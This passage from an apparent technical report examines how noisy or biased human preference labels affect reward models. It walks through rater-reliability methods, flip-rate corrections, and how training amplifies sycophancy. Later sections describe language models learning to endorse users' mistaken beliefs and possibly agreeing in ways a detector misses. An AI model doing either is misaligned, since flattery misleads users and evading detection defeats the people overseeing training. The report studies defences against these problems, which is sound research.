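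*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula in its method, BoRaEM: sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B))). Under this formula, a rater with a low but positive β struggles with close pairs but still gets very clear ones right. In CrowdBT, a rater with a β of 0.8 gets at least a fifth of even the clearest pairs wrong. BoRaEM therefore suits raters who have trouble telling responses apart, while CrowdBT suits those whose attention lapses.

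Shejole and colleagues tested these methods on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. They also tested FactorBT, which assumes that raters who aren't following the scores are responding to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen.

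| Method | Accuracy on ages | Accuracy on reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| CrowdBT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| FactorBT | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gains were small, particularly on the ages dataset, whose creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions. They grew when the researchers added simulated spammers until these made up 44% of the workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always chose the same side and some deliberately gave wrong answers. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training deteriorated badly, while the methods that estimate reliability held up much better. But unlike a rater who defers to confident answers, none of the simulated spammers favoured a type of content.

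### Correcting for a known flip rate

Many preference datasets have one label per pair and no rater IDs, so developers can't estimate each rater's reliability. They can still correct for the overall error rate if they know it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. Its method was designed for direct preference optimisation (DPO) but also works for reward models.

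Training normally minimises a loss L, which is large when the model gives the recorded choice a low probability. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a rater really prefers A, and the label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two possibilities cancels the terms for B and leaves the ordinary loss for A, so the flips make no difference on average.

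For a single pair with many labels, the correction amounts to

true share = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the coin-flip example from the start of this report, 30% of labels were random, which reduced the accurate answer's share from 60% to 57%. Half of those random labels are right by chance, so ε is 15%, and the correction gives (0.57 − 0.15)/0.7 = 60%.

A common alternative, label smoothing, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence in any one label, but it doesn't recover the original preference. In the example, it would move the 57% to about 55%, further from the true value.

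The correction increases the remaining random error. In the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so a developer needs about twice as many labels to compensate for a flip rate of 15% and about 21 times as many for a rate of 39%.

The developer also has to know ε, and estimates for the same dataset vary widely. Wu puts the existing error in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters. But if both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flags 39% of the labels as noise. With a recorded share of 57%, flip rates of 12.5%, 25% and 39% would give corrected shares of 59%, 64% and 82%. Some of this estimated error is probably sincere disagreement, which a developer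 may not want to correct.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on labels left out of training. If those labels come from the same raters, they contain the same errors. When the errors all lean one way, the value that performs best may be the one that best reproduces them.

### A different flip rate for each comparison

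A rater is more likely to make a mistake comparing two long, similar answers than two short, very different ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, their formula for that choice is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p),

where ε depends on the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. Training alternates between improving the estimates of ε and improving the language model. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no influence, and above 0.5 the model learns from the reversed label.

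The method did well on artificial errors, but these were more predictable than real mistakes. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a small model trained with their method picked the better answer 71% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained with ordinary DPO. They had flipped exactly those pairs whose features put them above a threshold, so the method had only to learn which features predicted a flip and could then reverse those labels.

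Without added flips, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but a judge model still preferred the generated answers to the starting model's answers about 67% of the time. This is not a test on human mistakes either, because UltraFeedback's preferences came from an AI.

Later methods try to identify individual errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct, flipped or really a tie, and it outperformed its competitors when 5% to 30% of labels were randomly flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared PLC-DPO with its own method in simulations. PLC-DPO found nearly every flip but also flagged 14% to 18% of the correct labels, so roughly two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

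The same paper simulated label flips that depended on the answers' features and that pulled the learned preferences in the wrong direction. Its own method did best but reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566.

### A correction that makes the error worse

All these corrections can fail on the main example from the start of the report, in which 30% of labels went automatically to the confident answer and the accurate answer's share fell from 60% to 42%. Suppose the developer somehow learns that 30% of labels are careless. Liu and colleagues model a careless label as a coin flip, and a developer who makes the same assumption would set ε to 15% and calculate

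(0.42 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 39%.

The correction moves the figure further from 60%. In reward scores, it widens the accurate answer's deficit from 0.32 to 0.47.

| Assumption about the careless 30% | Corrected share for the accurate answer |
|---|---|
| They are coin flips | 39% |
| They all go to the confident answer | 60% |
| They all go to the accurate answer | 17% |

Correcting for labels chosen at random moves each response's share of the preferences further from 50%, in the direction it already leans. This can restore a lead that random error has narrowed, but it can't change which response wins. Here deference has already changed the winner, so the correction increases the model's confidence in the wrong response.

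Allowing the flip rate to vary between pairs doesn't solve this. The formula used by Xu and colleagues could produce the 42% with an ε of 0.9, since 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. But when the accurate answer is also the confident one, attentive raters again favour it 60 to 40, and the automatic labels raise its share to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 72%. No flip rate between 0 and 1 can produce that figure, because flipping labels that start at 60% can only give a share between 40% and 60%. Deference moves labels only towards the confident answer, whereas the features Xu and colleagues use don't depend on which answer won.

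### How careful raters come to look unreliable

Reliability models have a related problem, because they judge raters by how well they match an estimated consensus. Suppose 10% of pairs contain a wrong answer that sounds convincing. Each rater is right on 90% of the other pairs. On the misleading pairs, 60% of raters always pick the convincing answer, and the other 40% check it and are right 90% of the time. With enough raters per pair, the majority will be right on the ordinary pairs and wrong on the misleading ones.

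| Raters | Match the truth | Match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Those who defer | 81% | 91% |
| Those who check | 90% | 82% |

A model that learns reliability from the majority would score the deferring raters as more reliable than the careful ones. With two possible labels, the Dawid–Skene method would give each deferring rater's vote about 1.5 times as much weight as a careful rater's. Huang and colleagues' weighting would then make this worse by giving extra influence to the pairs on which the deferring raters agree.

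If every pair were misleading, the careful raters would match the majority so rarely that the model would treat them as reliably wrong and count their votes for the other side. The labels alone can't prevent this, because reversing every answer's score in the CrowdBT formula and replacing every β with 1 − β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The model therefore fits the data equally well whether the majority is right and the minority reliably wrong, or the other way round. Choosing between the two requires something beyond the labels, usually an assumption that most raters are right. According to Shejole and colleagues, CrowdBT itself needs gold questions to set the raters' initial reliabilities.

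Some models try to represent bias directly. BARP, another method in their comparison, adds a term for each rater's bias towards a group of items. If the group were confident answers, the probability of choosing a confident answer A over a hedged answer B would be

sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + the rater's bias).

These probabilities would stay the same if every confident answer's score were one point higher and every rater's bias were one point lower. BARP can therefore detect that one rater defers more than another, but not how much they all defer. Screen position is much easier to handle because software can show the same answer on either side.

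### How optimisation amplifies the raters' bias

A reward model that has learned the raters' bias passes it on to the language model, often in a stronger form. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for one bias, a preference for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief.

Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal solution,

new odds of endorsing the mistake = old odds × m₁/m₀,

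where m₁ is the average of e^(reward/λ) over the original model's endorsing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the original model endorses mistakes 20% of the time, every endorsing answer scores 0.2 points above every correcting one, and λ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by e², or 7.4, and the model then endorses mistakes 65% of the time. A model that never endorsed mistakes to begin with would be unaffected, because there would be nothing to amplify.

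Under a strong penalty, whether training raises or lowers endorsement depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under a weaker one, a few high-scoring answers can determine the result. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 90% of endorsing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score +0.5. Endorsing answers then score lower on average, so a developer who compared only the averages would expect training to reduce endorsement. With λ at 1, endorsement does fall, from 20% to 18%, but with λ at 0.1 it rises to 79%, because the model learns to write the few endorsing answers that score well.

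Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap only to comparisons between an answer that endorses a mistake in the prompt and one that corrects it, so developers have a relatively small set of labels to examine first. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt chooses the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They did not test this, but it would fit the strong preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts.

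Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a mistaken belief:

penalty = λ × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the first example, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the advantage that endorsing answers had. In the second, with λ at 0.1, it is 0.27. The model then endorses mistakes as often as it did originally. This method prevents an increase while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

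The correction requires a list of prompts in which the user is known to be wrong, and a detector that recognises even implied endorsement. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own minimal version in full training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

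Preventing an increase in sycophancy may also achieve little, because most of the sycophancy in the models Yang and colleagues tested was there before preference training, and this penalty would not reduce it. The penalty also targets one known bias, so raters' preference for a confident tone would need its own detector and penalty.

### Information from outside the labels

In the main example, the developer sees a share of 42% and needs to know how many labels are automatic and which answer they favour. Raters' agreement, consistency and response times can't provide this information, but three other sources can, each under its own assumptions.

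Pairs with verified answers are the most direct way to estimate how many labels are automatic. Suppose the developer adds pairs in which one answer sounds confident but is known to be wrong, and attentive raters with time to check would choose the accurate answer 95% of the time. If the accurate answer wins only 66.5% of the labels, then 0.665/0.95 = 70% of labels are attentive, and the other 30% go automatically to the confident answer. Dividing the 42% support on the unverified pairs by 0.7 recovers the true 60%. But this assumes raters defer equally often on both kinds of pair. If 40% of labels on the unverified pairs are automatic, perhaps because those pairs are harder to check, attentive support is 0.42/0.6 = 70%.

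Randomised presentation avoids the need for known answers. The developer writes each answer in a confident and a hedged version with the same content. Half of the raters see the accurate answer hedged and its rival confident, and the other half see the reverse. If the accurate answer wins 42% of the time in the first group and 72% in the second, the 30-point difference is the share of labels that follow tone. Among the remaining 70% of labels, the accurate answer wins 42/70, which is again 60%. This method applies the split-sample test from survey research to tone, and it assumes that raters defer to the confident answer equally often in both groups. It also treats tone as irrelevant, but some people may sincerely prefer a confident style, so the developer has to decide whether the reward model should learn that preference.

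A developer could also pay a small group of raters to check both answers against reliable sources and record that they did. If these raters judged 400 randomly chosen pairs of this kind, their estimate of a 60% share would have a margin of error of about five points, which is precise enough to show that 42% is wrong. The developer could then use the checked labels to identify which ordinary raters are reliable, without relying on the majority. However, people with the expertise to check a medical or legal answer may want a different style or level of detail from the people who will use the model. The developer can use the experts' judgements of accuracy to correct the ordinary raters' labels, but should not automatically replace everyone else's preferences about style and detail with theirs.
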